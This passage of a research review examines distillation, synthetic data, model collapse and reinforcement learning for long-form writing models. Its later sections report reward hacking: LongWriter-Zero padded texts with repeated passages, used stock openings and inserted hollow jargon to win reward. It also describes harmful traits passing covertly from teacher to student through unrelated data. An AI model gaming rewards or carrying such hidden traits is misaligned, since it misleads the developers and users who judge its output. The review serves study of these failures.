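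One proposed remedy divides each answer's reward by the share of its sampled group that reached the same outcome. If ten sampled answers are all correct and earn a reward of 1, but nine reach one outcome and the tenth reaches another, each of the nine gets $1/0.9 \approx 1.11$ and the tenth gets $1/0.1 = 10$. In an idealised setting, each outcome's share becomes proportional to its reward, so equally good outcomes become equally common. On a small grid world with four equally good goals, this method brought the model's distribution about nine times closer to the intended one than GRPO did.

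Using it for prose raises two problems. First, if answers appear in proportion to their reward, mediocre ones appear too often. With only two possible answers, one scoring 0.9 and the other 0.3, the worse would still appear a quarter of the time. Second, no two essays are identical, so a developer would first have to decide which differences make them different answers.

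## Whether a model can write better than the model that taught it

Critics say that training on synthetic examples limits a student model's quality as well as its variety, because a model that learns by copying can at best become as good as the model it copies.

### What the ceiling argument assumes

Let $Q(y)$ be the quality of an answer, $q$ the teacher's distribution and $p$ the student's. The SFT loss is lowest when $p = q$, and then

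$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[Q(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[Q(y)]$$

A student model that imitates its teacher perfectly writes as well as the teacher on average and makes the same mistakes at the same rate. If the teacher invents a quotation in four essays out of a hundred, so does the student. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns of a further risk, "teacher hacking", in which the student overfits to one teacher's flaws.

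But $q$ describes the teacher as the developer used it, and the developer may have got better output from it than a user would. This is how GPT-3 could improve by training on its own answers, which Wang and colleagues had obtained by giving it worked examples. It is also how AgentWrite's student learned to write longer texts than its teacher would when asked directly.

A student can also outperform its teacher by always choosing its most probable answer. Suppose a teacher gets a sum right 60 per cent of the time and otherwise gives one of 40 wrong answers, each 1 per cent of the time. A perfect copy of the teacher that always chose its most probable answer would be right every time. This method does little for prose, because the most probable opening is the most common one and not necessarily the best.

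### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues' *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) provides the best-known evidence for a quality limit. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's conversations, most of which users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the fine-tuned models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70 per cent of the best fine-tuned model's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

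The student models learned ChatGPT's style very well. The researchers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts. As a baseline, they also measured how closely a second sample of ChatGPT's answers matched the first.

| | LLaMA before imitation | After 150 million tokens | ChatGPT, second sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list where ChatGPT did | 13% | 81% | 83% |
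| Writes a summary paragraph where ChatGPT did | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

The imitation models did not match ChatGPT's factual accuracy. On Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before it was trained to imitate ChatGPT and 15 afterward, while ChatGPT scored 31. Some of that drop may be due to format, because the test requires an exact match and the imitation models had learned to answer conversationally. But when Gudibande and colleagues trained the same model on 6,000 synthetic questions and answers like those in the test, it scored 27, so imitation did improve the narrow skill that the examples covered.

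They concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining and that a little fine-tuning mainly changes how it presents that knowledge. If so, the student's own base model usually limits it more than the teacher does. The models are long obsolete, but the experiment still shows how a student can please raters by copying the teacher's headings, lists and confident tone.

### What changed when students copied reasoning

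In 2025, imitation produced large gains in ability. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) trained a series of seven-billion-parameter students on the reasoning of stronger models, using SFT and no reinforcement learning. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, their forerunner trained on 17,000 examples solved 12.7 per cent of the problems. Later versions trained on 114,000, one million and 1.2 million examples solved 25.3, 38.7 and 53.3 per cent. The questions and the choice of teacher also improved between versions, so the number of examples doesn't explain the whole gain.

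These gains are broadly consistent with the 2023 result. About 850,000 of the last dataset's 1.2 million examples were mathematics, so this was again targeted imitation, but with far more data and a better base model. A million synthetic essays might not improve a model's essays as much.

Student models also seem to gain by copying the teacher's way of working through problems. *ReJump* (2025) found that distilled models succeeded on a smaller share of their individual attempts than their base models did. The distilled models still solved more problems, because they tried more and different solutions within one answer.

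None of this shows a student outperforming its teacher. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, trained five base models on the solutions of each of 11 teachers. In all 55 pairs, the student scored below its teacher on the average of four mathematics tests. The closest student, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, scored 68.8 to its teacher's 71.0. However, each student was trained on only 5,000 problems, and most scored far below any limit their teachers might set. The smallest scored between 18 and 34, while its teachers scored between 71 and 92. Guha and colleagues leave open whether a student with enough data would level off near its teacher's score or exceed it.

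Imitating a teacher can make a student worse. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, reran an earlier study of teachers and added the student's score before distillation, which that study had left out. In most of the mathematics set-ups, training on the teacher's reasoning lowered the student's score. These students could already follow instructions and do mathematics. Distillation usually helped on 15 puzzle-like tasks where the teachers scored more than 30 points higher than the students.

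### Picking the teacher's best answers

The teacher's usual quality no longer limits the student if a developer samples several answers to each prompt and keeps the best, because the student then learns from a better distribution of answers than the teacher usually produces.

Suppose the quality of a teacher's answers follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A selector scores $n$ answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, and its scores have a correlation of $\rho$ with true quality. The average quality of the kept answers is

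$$\mathbb{E}[Q_{\text{kept}}] = \mu + \rho\,\sigma\,m_n$$

where $m_n$ is the average maximum of $n$ draws from a standard bell curve. It is 1.03 for four draws, 1.42 for eight and 1.77 for sixteen. With a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1, the best of eight answers averages about 8.42 if the selector is perfect. With a correlation of 0.5 it averages about 7.71. The weaker selector would need nearly 300 samples per prompt to reach 8.42, so a better judge is usually worth more than a larger budget.

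A student that copied the kept answers perfectly would beat the teacher's average in either case. The developer could then sample from the student and select again, which is close to reinforcement learning. But the answers kept by a perfect selector have a standard deviation of only 0.61, so a second round would add about 0.87 points, compared with 1.42 in the first. The developer also can't select an answer that the teacher never writes.

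The formula also doesn't show what other features the selector gives higher scores to. Suppose a teacher ends 30 per cent of its essays with a summary, and the selector scores those essays one standard deviation higher on average. Keeping the highest-scoring of every eight essays then raises the share with a summary to about 62 per cent, even if the summaries don't make the essays better.

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested selection directly in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*. Google's Gemma 2 9B wrote five answers to each request, and a reward model chose the best and the worst. The researchers trained one student on the best answers, one on the worst and one on ordinary samples, then averaged each student's win rates on two tests of instruction following.

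| Student | Best of five | Ordinary sample | Worst of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Minitron 4B | 13.9 | 13.8 | 12.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 17.4 | 16.8 | 15.1 |

As expected, choosing the best answers helped and choosing the worst ones hurt, but the harm was much larger than the benefit. Perhaps the reward model was better at identifying poor answers than excellent ones, or the teacher's ordinary answers were already close to its best.

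Filtering for correct answers can also fail to help. Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 answers to mathematics questions and tried several ways of selecting half of them. Student models averaged 65.6 on mathematics tests when trained on the full set, 64.8 when trained on a random half, and 61.4 when trained on answers that a GPT model had verified. An answer with a wrong final result may still contain many useful steps, and a filter that removes hard questions along with wrong answers loses useful training data.

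So selection can, in principle, let a student model write better than its teacher, but these experiments found small gains and none showed a student surpassing its teacher.

### Why the strongest model may not be the best teacher

Xu and colleagues tested 20 teachers on five small base models and found that stronger teachers often produced weaker students, which suggests that the teacher's quality is not the main limit. Gemma 2 9B was a better teacher than Gemma 2 27B, and Llama 3.1 70B was better than the 405B version. In a comparison of seven teachers for one student, GPT-4 came last with 5.7 points, and Qwen2.5 72B came first with 16.2. The researchers suspect that GPT-4's shorter answers led to lower scores from the automatic judge, but GPT-4's student also had the lowest score on the one measure that corrects for length.

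Later work on reasoning and on agents (models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer) gave similar results. Guha and colleagues found that QwQ-32B produced better students than DeepSeek-R1, although DeepSeek-R1 scored higher on several of the target tests. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compared five models as teachers of an eight-billion-parameter agent. GPT-5.3-Codex was the best at the tasks but the worst teacher. Its student averaged 11.9, while the students of the top three teachers averaged about 18.

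One explanation is that small students can't follow very advanced solutions. Yang and colleagues propose a measure of fit that a developer can compute before training. For each token of a teacher's answer, they take its rank in the student's predictions and its surprisal, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the student gives it. The score for a whole answer is

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{average rank}}{\text{average surprisal}}$$

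and a lower score is better. A token to which the student gives a probability of 0.9 ranks first and has a surprisal of 0.11, a ratio of 9.5, so there is little left to learn from it. A token with a probability of 0.002 at rank 60 has a ratio of 9.7 and is probably too foreign. A token with a probability of 0.1 at rank 3 has a ratio of 1.3: the student would seldom write it but finds it plausible. Across the 11 teachers, this score had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the students' later results in mathematics. Nobody would want to choose a teacher of prose on that evidence alone, but the measure needs no correct answers, so a developer could try it on essays.

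Some evidence favors stronger teachers. In *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), the strongest of three teachers produced the best student on a fixed set of questions. Kajitsuka and colleagues object that earlier research trained students only on problems that both the weak and the strong teacher had solved, which discards the strong teacher's main advantage. When they kept every correct answer, the stronger teacher was as good or better wherever the two differed greatly in ability, mostly because it supplied more correct examples. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) still treats the choice of teacher as an open problem, since a correct solution may contain steps that a given student can't continue from.

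### Training on model output again and again

When each model learns from the output of the one before it, errors may accumulate into model collapse, which Shumailov and colleagues described in 2024. According to *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025), Shumailov's team demonstrated collapse in OPT-125m, a very small language model, and traced it to three kinds of error: the sample is finite, the model can't represent the true distribution exactly, and training doesn't find the best fit. Schaffelder and Gatt describe collapse as a gradual loss of the ability to model human text. They also cite work in which repeated training on a model's own output reduced variety of wording and syntax more than variety of meaning.

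Finite samples are enough to cause a loss. Suppose texts open in one of two ways, each model copies its data perfectly, and each generation consists of $n$ new texts. Let $H_t$ be the expected chance that two random texts in generation $t$ open differently. If every generation replaces the last, then

$$H_t = H_0\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^t$$

After 100 generations, 63 per cent of this variety is lost if each generation has 100 texts, and 1 per cent if each has 10,000.

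*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser and colleagues, 2024) objects that developers don't throw away their old data. When synthetic texts accumulated next to the real ones, collapse no longer occurred. The two-opening example shows why. If each model trains on the original $n$ texts and all later ones, a new batch makes up a shrinking share of the total, and

$$H_t = H_0 \prod_{k=1}^{t}\left(1 - \frac{1}{n(k+1)^2}\right)$$

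With 100 texts per generation, the loss now stays below 1 per cent however long the process continues.

That protection covers random losses but not a consistent bias. If each model samples at a temperature of 0.6, an opening found in 90 per cent of the original texts appears in 97.5 per cent of the accumulated collection after five generations, and its share keeps rising. A model trained on the accumulated mixture can also end up worse than one trained on the real data alone, according to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025).

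Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) counts eight definitions in the literature, some of them conflicting, and argues that writers have exaggerated the threat. Following that list, *Context Collapse* (2026) describes, among others, a sudden fall in performance, error that grows without bound, variance that shrinks towards zero, and the loss of some modes of the real data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) favors judging a single chain of models rather than the average of many, because a developer trains only one.

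The shrinking variance and lost modes matter most for complaints about formulaic prose. Ordinary distillation also involves only a short chain of models. In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), a model that trains only on another model's output doesn't collapse as long as the other model draws on stable sources. A developer who fine-tunes once on one teacher model's essays should therefore worry more about copying the teacher model's writing habits than about collapse.

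### Coherence over thousands of tokens

A story can have fine sentences and still change a character's name from Clara to Karen on page eight. This error barely raises the SFT loss. If the student gives "Clara" a probability of 0.01 where it should have given 0.99, the loss on that token is 4.61 instead of 0.01, which adds only 0.0009 to the average loss over 5,000 tokens.

Small improvements on such tokens matter a great deal to a reader. If the story mentions Clara 60 times and the student gets each mention right with a probability of 0.99, the chance of at least one wrong name is 45 per cent. Cutting that to 5 per cent requires a probability of about 0.9991 per mention, which lowers the average loss by only 0.0001. Training does correct the student strongly when it gives the right name a very low probability, but a developer can't tell from the average loss whether the student is coherent.

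Exposure bias adds to the problem. Every training example has one sister with one name, so none shows the student how to continue after it has switched from "Clara" to "Karen". It may go back to Clara, keep Karen or invent a second sister.

Results on long texts support a moderate version of this claim. Pham and colleagues' student, trained on human prose, often lost coherence towards the end, as exposure bias would predict. Bai and colleagues' student wrote far longer texts than before and scored higher for overall quality. Neither study tested whether the student would recover from a planted error.

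Reasoning models are the best evidence that next-token training can produce long, coherent text. Guha and colleagues trained student models on answers thousands of tokens long, in which a late step is useless if it contradicts an early one, and the students solved half the problems in a hard competition. In their work on agents, Raoof and colleagues found that discarding examples with fewer than five turns produced better students than two other filters did, even when they matched the number of training tokens.

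Training on reasoning traces and agents' logs may have succeeded because they often contain a wrong turn followed by a correction, which shows the student how to recover. *ReJump* found that distilled models checked their work more than their base models did, though they also showed more of what the paper calls forgetting. A finished essay shows only the corrected result, so developers could try adding drafts with their errors and repairs to the training data.

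A test could adapt the method of *Beyond Imitation*, which gives a student model part of a correct solution and counts how often it finishes successfully. For fiction, a researcher could give the student the first half of a story twice, once intact and once with a name changed in the middle, and compare the endings. On-policy distillation, which *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) reports for the Qwen3 and Gemma models, addresses the problem during training because the student learns from text it wrote itself, including its mistakes. Rewards for whole texts also train the student on its own writing.

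### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A student model may inherit traits from its teacher that no reader could find in the training examples. Cloud and colleagues named this subliminal learning in 2025. They told a model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers, then removed any output that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a copy of the same model on the rest. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student chose the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Broadly harmful behaviour also passed from teacher to student through numbers.

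Gisler and colleagues extended the experiment to ordinary prose. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase sentences on other subjects, and a second model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Training on these paraphrases raised a student's preference for dolphins by 19.1 points and for eagles by 11.1 points, compared with training on paraphrases from a teacher without the instruction. The preference for wolves and elephants rose by only two or three points, and the result for owls was not significant. When the teacher instructed to love dolphins faithfully paraphrased insults to dolphins, the student's preference for them still rose by 18.1 points.

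Researchers disagree about when this effect occurs. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. In the paper's experiments, the effect was strongest with medium-sized matrices and disappeared when all the parameters were trained. It also depended on the system prompt. A student trained by a teacher that favoured wolves named the wolf in 50.4 per cent of answers with the system prompt used in training, and in 12.9 per cent with no system prompt.

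Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect when they trained all the parameters of a 160-million-parameter model. So LoRA can't be necessary in general, though it may be in larger models. The two teams used different models and training settings. Tang and colleagues also varied how closely teacher and student were related, and counted the students whose preference for the animal exceeded that of every control student.

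| Teacher and student | Share of students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

A teacher's preference can therefore transfer to a student that does not share its origin, but only weakly. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests this is because the preference shifts the teacher's internal activity in a direction partly specific to that model, so the traces it leaves in the text have less effect on a different model.

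Part of the signal is how often the biased teacher begins a sequence with each number. Tang and colleagues had an unbiased model write number sequences, then replaced the numbers with random draws that matched only this frequency. These sequences still passed on 40 to 92 per cent of the preference in the small Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo models. Tang and colleagues also found transfer in on-policy distillation, where the student writes all the text and only the teacher's probabilities carry the preference.

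Most of these experiments concern favourite animals, and none tested a writing habit. Style hardly needs to spread this way, since LLaMA learned ChatGPT's lists from examples that contained them. But if a developer deletes "a testament to" from the examples, the student may still learn the teacher's preference for such phrases, especially if the two models are closely related. Xu and colleagues found that students learned best from teachers of their own family, so the best teachers may also pass on the most traits that can't be seen in the examples.

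## Training a long-form writing model by reward instead of examples

A developer can keep a student model from copying a teacher's habits by training it without example answers. DeepSeek did this for reasoning in 2025 with R1-Zero, skipping supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and applying GRPO directly to a base model. The rewards came from fixed rules, such as comparing an answer with the problem's known solution. Wu and colleagues took the same approach with LongWriter-Zero, a model that writes texts of thousands of words. An essay has no known solution, so they had to build a different kind of reward.

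### Prompts and settings

LongWriter-Zero started from Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from Alibaba. The training prompts were real users' requests from two collections of chatbot conversations, WildChat for English and LMSYS-Chat for Chinese. A reasoning model, QwQ-32B, kept only the requests that called for a long piece of original writing.

The final model's reinforcement learning (RL) stage ran for 150 steps of 32 prompts each, so it used at most 4,800 different prompts. Outputs could be up to 14,000 tokens long, and the sampling temperature was 0.8. Wu and colleagues left out the KL penalty, so only GRPO's limit on each update restrained the model's drift from its starting distribution.

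### Rewards for length, quality and format

QwQ-32B also predicted a suitable range of lengths for each prompt. If a user asks for 3,000 words, the range is 2,700 to 3,300. If the user gives no number, QwQ-32B estimates one from the kind of text, such as 800 to 1,000 words for a high school essay. An answer of $L$ words then earns

$$r_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } L_{\text{lower}} \le L \le L_{\text{upper}} \\[4pt] \dfrac{L}{L_{\text{lower}}} & \text{if } L < L_{\text{lower}} \\[8pt] \dfrac{L_{\text{max}} - L}{L_{\text{max}} - L_{\text{upper}}} & \text{if } L > L_{\text{upper}} \end{cases}$$

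For the 3,000-word request, an answer of 1,350 words gets a reward of 0.5, and any answer within the range gets 1. Above 3,300 words, the reward falls in a straight line and reaches zero at $L_{\text{max}}$. The paper gives no value for $L_{\text{max}}$. The highest upper limit that QwQ-32B could predict was 12,000 words. If $L_{\text{max}}$ were also 12,000, an answer of 6,000 words would get 0.69.

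This reward only counts words, so ten copies of a 300-word paragraph would get the full score. A second reward, for format, is meant to prevent that. It checks that the output has the required parts in the right order, and it falls when passages repeat the same ideas.

The third reward is for quality. Wu and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry formula to fine-tune Qwen2.5-72B on pairs of answers that people had compared. The resulting reward model gives each text one score, meant to cover fluency, coherence and helpfulness. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't check facts in detail.

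If they had simply added the three rewards, the one with the widest range of scores would have dominated. They therefore computed a separate GRPO advantage for each reward and averaged the results:

$$A_{\text{final}} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(A_{\text{length}} + A_{\text{write}} + A_{\text{format}}\right)$$

This puts the rewards on the same scale, but it can also give a tiny difference a large effect. Suppose three of four answers to the 3,000-word request are within the range and the fourth stops at 2,600 words. The length rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.96, which give advantages of +0.58 for the first three and −1.73 for the fourth. The fourth answer would get the same −1.73 if it had stopped after one sentence, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Suppose the fourth answer is also by far the best written and the other three tie on writing quality. Its writing advantage is +1.73, which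 is canceled out because it fell 100 words short of the range.

Later projects have used milder length penalties. Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026), in *POLARIS*, trained a small model to write stories and found that training was often unstable when the length penalty was dominant. For a 3,000-word request, their penalty is zero between 2,550 and 3,750 words, 0.47 at 1,350 words and, unless the developer has set a separate cap, 0.60 at 6,000 words. They also had to correct for a bias towards short stories, which give a judge fewer sentences to find fault with. To do this, they multiply the total score by the square root of the ratio of the story's length to the target length, so a story at a quarter of the requested length keeps half its score.

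### Planning first, and reading more books

Wu and colleagues trained three versions of the model. The first wrote its answer directly. The second was prompted to plan first by making an outline, choosing a style, thinking about the audience and reviewing the result. Early in training, the second version's writing reward was close to zero because the base model still had to learn to produce a plan followed by a text, but it later overtook the first version.

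The plans grew longer during training and then levelled off, whereas in mathematics longer reasoning can keep helping almost without limit. Wu and colleagues suggest that beyond a certain point a plan becomes a draft of the text, which uses space and adds little.

For the third version, the base model had further pretraining on 30 billion tokens before RL began. Books made up 85 per cent of this material, with Chinese novels alone at 40 per cent, and most of the rest was web writing and industry reports. The last 1 per cent was reasoning text that the second version had written. If the percentages refer to tokens, that is about 300 million tokens of synthetic text. The final model therefore used synthetic data, and the writing reward needed human labels in every version, contrary to the abstract's claim that the approach works "without relying on any annotated or synthetic data".

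### Ratings against supervised fine-tuning

For comparison, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on writing requests from ShareGPT and on the long synthetic examples from *LongWriter*. They did the same with the version of the base model trained on the extra books.

Their main test, Arena-Write, has 100 requests. Qwen2.5-72B compares a model's answer to each request with the answers of six other models, and the wins and losses determine the model's Elo rating, as in chess. On the usual scale, a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games in eleven. The second test, WritingBench, has about 1,200 requests, and a small critic model scores the answers from 1 to 10.

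| Training | Plans first | Arena-Write | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | No | 964 | 8.08 |
| RL | No | 668 | 8.04 |
| RL | Yes | 1221 | 8.12 |
| Extra pretraining, then SFT | No | 971 | not reported |
| Extra pretraining, then RL | Yes | 1447 | 8.69 |

Starting from the same base model, RL with planning was rated 257 points higher than SFT on Arena-Write, which corresponds to winning about 81 per cent of direct comparisons. The extra pretraining added 226 points to the RL model's rating and only 7 to the SFT model's. Wu and colleagues conclude that the quality of the examples limits SFT, while RL can make use of a stronger base model.

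WritingBench gives much less support to this conclusion. From the same base model, RL with planning scored 8.12 and SFT scored 8.08, nearly a tie. Wu and colleagues point out that WritingBench consists mostly of formal and professional documents, and that its small critic may be easy to fool with particular words. These objections are fair, but they also apply to the final model's 8.69, the paper's headline result.

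That score put LongWriter-Zero level with Qwen3-235B, a much larger model that scored 8.68, and ahead of DeepSeek-R1 at 8.55. Its weakest subject was literature and art, where it scored 8.4, against 8.7 for Qwen3-235B and 8.6 for DeepSeek-R1. Of the six subjects, this is probably the most relevant to whether RL can make prose less artificial.

Wu and colleagues also collected 200 requests from real users and had GPT-4.1 compare LongWriter-Zero's answers with those of six leading models. LongWriter-Zero won at least 62 per cent of the comparisons with each model, counting a tie as half a win. Three human annotators repeated the comparisons with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. They declared more ties than GPT-4.1 did but still preferred LongWriter-Zero. This is good evidence that people liked its answers, but it doesn't show whether RL works better than SFT, because the annotators never saw the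 SFT model's answers.

A smaller version with 14 billion parameters scored 1198 on Arena-Write and 8.49 on WritingBench, compared with 744 and 7.60 for Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Training by reward therefore also works for the smaller model, but nobody has repeated the comparison with SFT on synthetic long texts at that size.

### Why the comparison doesn't isolate reinforcement learning

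The first RL model, which didn't plan, finished training 296 points below the SFT model on Arena-Write. At that gap, it would win only about 15 per cent of direct comparisons. RL had raised its rating a great deal, from about 200 at the start of training, but not enough to match SFT. Only the model that combined RL with planning scored higher than the SFT model.

The comparison lacks an SFT model that also plans. Such a model would be easy to build because AgentWrite, the procedure behind the *LongWriter* examples, already writes an outline for every text. A developer could put each outline before its text and fine-tune on both. Planning would explain most of the gap if that model reached 1200, but the case for RL would be much stronger if it stayed near 964.

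The choice of judge may also have favoured RL. The writing reward model was fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-72B, which was also the judge on Arena-Write. Fine-tuning on human preferences must have changed the reward model's scores, but some of the original model's preferences probably remained, and the RL model was trained for 150 steps to match them. The SFT model had no such training. Wu and colleagues knew that judges tend to favour models from their own developer, so they chose opponents from other companies for the comparisons judged by GPT-4.1.

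The paper doesn't test its claim that synthetic examples are monotonous. Its measurements don't compare a model's answers with one another, so it has no count of repeated openings, layouts or plots for either kind of training. Both the SFT model and the RL model may well write every report to the same plan.

### Stock openings, padding and impressive words

Wu and colleagues are frank about what went wrong in training, and their list looks a lot like the complaints about synthetic data:

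- The model often began texts with a stock opening such as "Early morning...", because the writing reward model scored such openings highly.
- To reach the required length, it repeated passages with a few words changed, which the repetition check had difficulty catching.
- It inserted sophisticated-sounding terms where they added no meaning, because the writing reward model was slightly biased towards them.

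Adding stronger checks on format and repetition made these faults much rarer but didn't eliminate them. No teacher supplied the stock opening, so the model must have produced it occasionally by itself, and the reward made it common.

Scoring the whole text doesn't guarantee coherence either. The paper prints a ghost story that LongWriter-Zero wrote in response to a request for 400 words with "clear logic". The narrator remembers sitting in a rocking chair as a child while the mother hummed lullabies, but a few sentences later says that the mother died giving birth to the narrator. The model's plan had proposed the rocking chair as a "unique trait" to keep the ghost from being a cliché, yet the story Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for the same request is also about a haunted rocking chair. One story can't show how common such errors are, but Wu and colleagues chose this one as a showcase.

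Rajendhran and colleagues tested LongWriter-Zero on a larger scale, with 180 prompts for short stories of 1,000 to 12,000 words. It wrote about 10,000 words almost regardless of the length requested. The median was 10,990 words when the prompt asked for 2,000 to 3,000, and 10,863 when it asked for 8,000 to 12,000. In a typical story, 58 per cent of the lines repeated earlier lines word for word.

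The length reward should have discouraged this. With an $L_{\text{max}}$ of 12,000, a 10,990-word response to a 2,500-word request would receive a length reward of only 0.11. Evidently, what the model had learned about length didn't carry over to these prompts. Repetition was much less of a problem on WritingBench and LongBench-Write, where the model's answers averaged only 2,500 to 3,400 words.

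GPT-5.4 then scored the stories with a rubric that adds points for strengths and subtracts them for faults. LongWriter-Zero scored −27.1. An older *LongWriter* model with eight billion parameters, trained by SFT on synthetic examples, scored −2.0. Rajendhran and colleagues caution that the prompts were unlike those in LongWriter-Zero's training and that their rubric penalizes padding heavily. In pairwise comparisons on a general creative-writing benchmark, LongWriter-Zero ranked above the older model. Still, it is hard to claim that RL solved the problem of long-range structure if the resulting model can do this badly when asked for a short story.

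### Fairer comparisons since LongWriter-Zero

*Writing-RL* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the best available comparison of the two methods. It started with models that had already learned writing from examples, and continued training them in two ways on the same set of about 3,000 requests, each of which four strong models had answered. One way was further SFT on high-quality answers from among these. In the other, the model being trained wrote its own answers, and a judge model compared each with one of the existing answers. The reward was 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. After each win, the model's next answer to that request was compared with a slightly better one.

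The table gives average scores, out of 100, on three writing benchmarks.

| Model | At the start | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82.17 | 82.00 | 84.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.04 | 84.07 | 87.29 |

RL added two to three points to the benchmark scores, while further SFT brought no improvement. Human annotators also preferred the RL models' answers in a sample of 100 requests. This comparison avoids several problems of the earlier one, because SFT and RL started from the same model and used the same requests, and the benchmark judges differed from the training judge. The gain is much smaller than the one on Arena-Write, although the two scales are hard to compare.

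Some doubts remain about RL's advantage over SFT. For half of the requests, the training judge used written criteria of the same kind as WritingBench, so RL trained the model on what that benchmark measures. On LongBench-Write, the Qwen model scored nearly the same with RL (93.06) as with SFT (92.88). Its largest gap between the two methods, 4.3 points, was on a creative-writing benchmark, and is harder to attribute to the similarity between the judge's criteria and WritingBench's.

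The experiment supports using RL as a second stage, after SFT has stopped helping. It doesn't show that a developer can do without synthetic examples, because both students had started with thousands of them and the RL student also needed the strong models' answers as opponents. When Lei and colleagues gave it only the best available answers as opponents from the beginning, it hardly ever won, and its WritingBench score fell to 82.51, below the 83.71 it had before RL.

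RL also unexpectedly improved the models' reasoning about very long documents. On LongBench v2, which tests this skill, the Qwen model scored 29.6 before any training in writing, 27.6 after SFT and 31.8 after RL. The Llama model's scores followed the same pattern. Lei and colleagues suggest that a model has to keep track of what it has already written to write a good long text, and that this also helps it read. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it directly.

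Their tables also suggest that the examples in Wu and colleagues' comparison may have been a weak baseline. The Qwen model with seven billion parameters averaged 82.17 after SFT alone, while LongWriter-Zero, with 32 billion, averaged 76.65. The smaller model had trained on WritingBench's own training set, but its lead was much larger on the other two benchmarks than on WritingBench. Individually, though, the *LongWriter* examples don't seem especially bad. *Scaling Creative Writing Beyond Story-Centric Data with Attribute-Guided Genre Expansion* (2026) fine-tuned models on 2,000 examples from each of several datasets. Human raters gave the model trained on *LongWriter* examples a score of 57.7 and the best model 59.3. The number of examples and their range of subjects may therefore matter more than their individual quality.

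Rajendhran and colleagues compared SFT and RL on human writing. They took 1,388 stories from published anthologies, had a model write a matching prompt for each, and trained Qwen3.5-9B with each method. On their rubric, the model scored 18.5 before training, −60.6 after SFT and 49.7 after RL with GRPO. The rubric favours RL because it was also the RL reward, though with a different judge. But the order was the same on LongBench-Write, which was not used in training. The model scored 67.1 there before training, 37.5 after SFT and 82.1 after RL.

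None of the training stories were synthetic, so a teacher model's prose can't have caused the failure, although a model did write the reasoning that preceded each story. The cause may instead be a problem with this particular SFT run. For the shortest requests, the SFT model wrote nearly four times as many words as it should have, even though no story in its training data was longer than 4,000 words. A model that has learned properly from such stories ought to stop at a suitable length. Rajendhran and colleagues trained each model only once, so nobody knows whether other settings would have avoided the collapse.

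### UniCreative and the question of variety

*UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) went back to training without example answers. It applied GRPO to Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which had already been through general post-training. The reward model first writes criteria for each request, such as atmosphere for a horror story or warmth for a greeting card. It then compares two answers from the model being trained, and the winner gets 2 points and the loser −2.

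The reward also subtracts up to 5 points if a long text has no plan or a short text has one, and up to 5 more if a long text is too short or a short text is too long. For long texts, this puts having the required plan ahead of writing well. A novel chapter that wins its comparison but has no plan scores −3, while a worse chapter with a plan scores −2.

On WritingBench, the eight-billion-parameter model rose from 77.11 to 82.42 out of 100, compared with 80.30 for LongWriter-Zero in the same table. The smaller models gained more. However, Wei and colleagues compared each model only with itself before RL. They included no version trained on examples, so *UniCreative* doesn't repeat the SFT comparison.

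They also report that the larger models learned to tell which tasks need a plan. The eight-billion-parameter model's accuracy at this rose from 74.5 to 91.4 per cent. They call this an emergent ability, but the reward took away 5 points for every wrong choice, so the training taught it directly.

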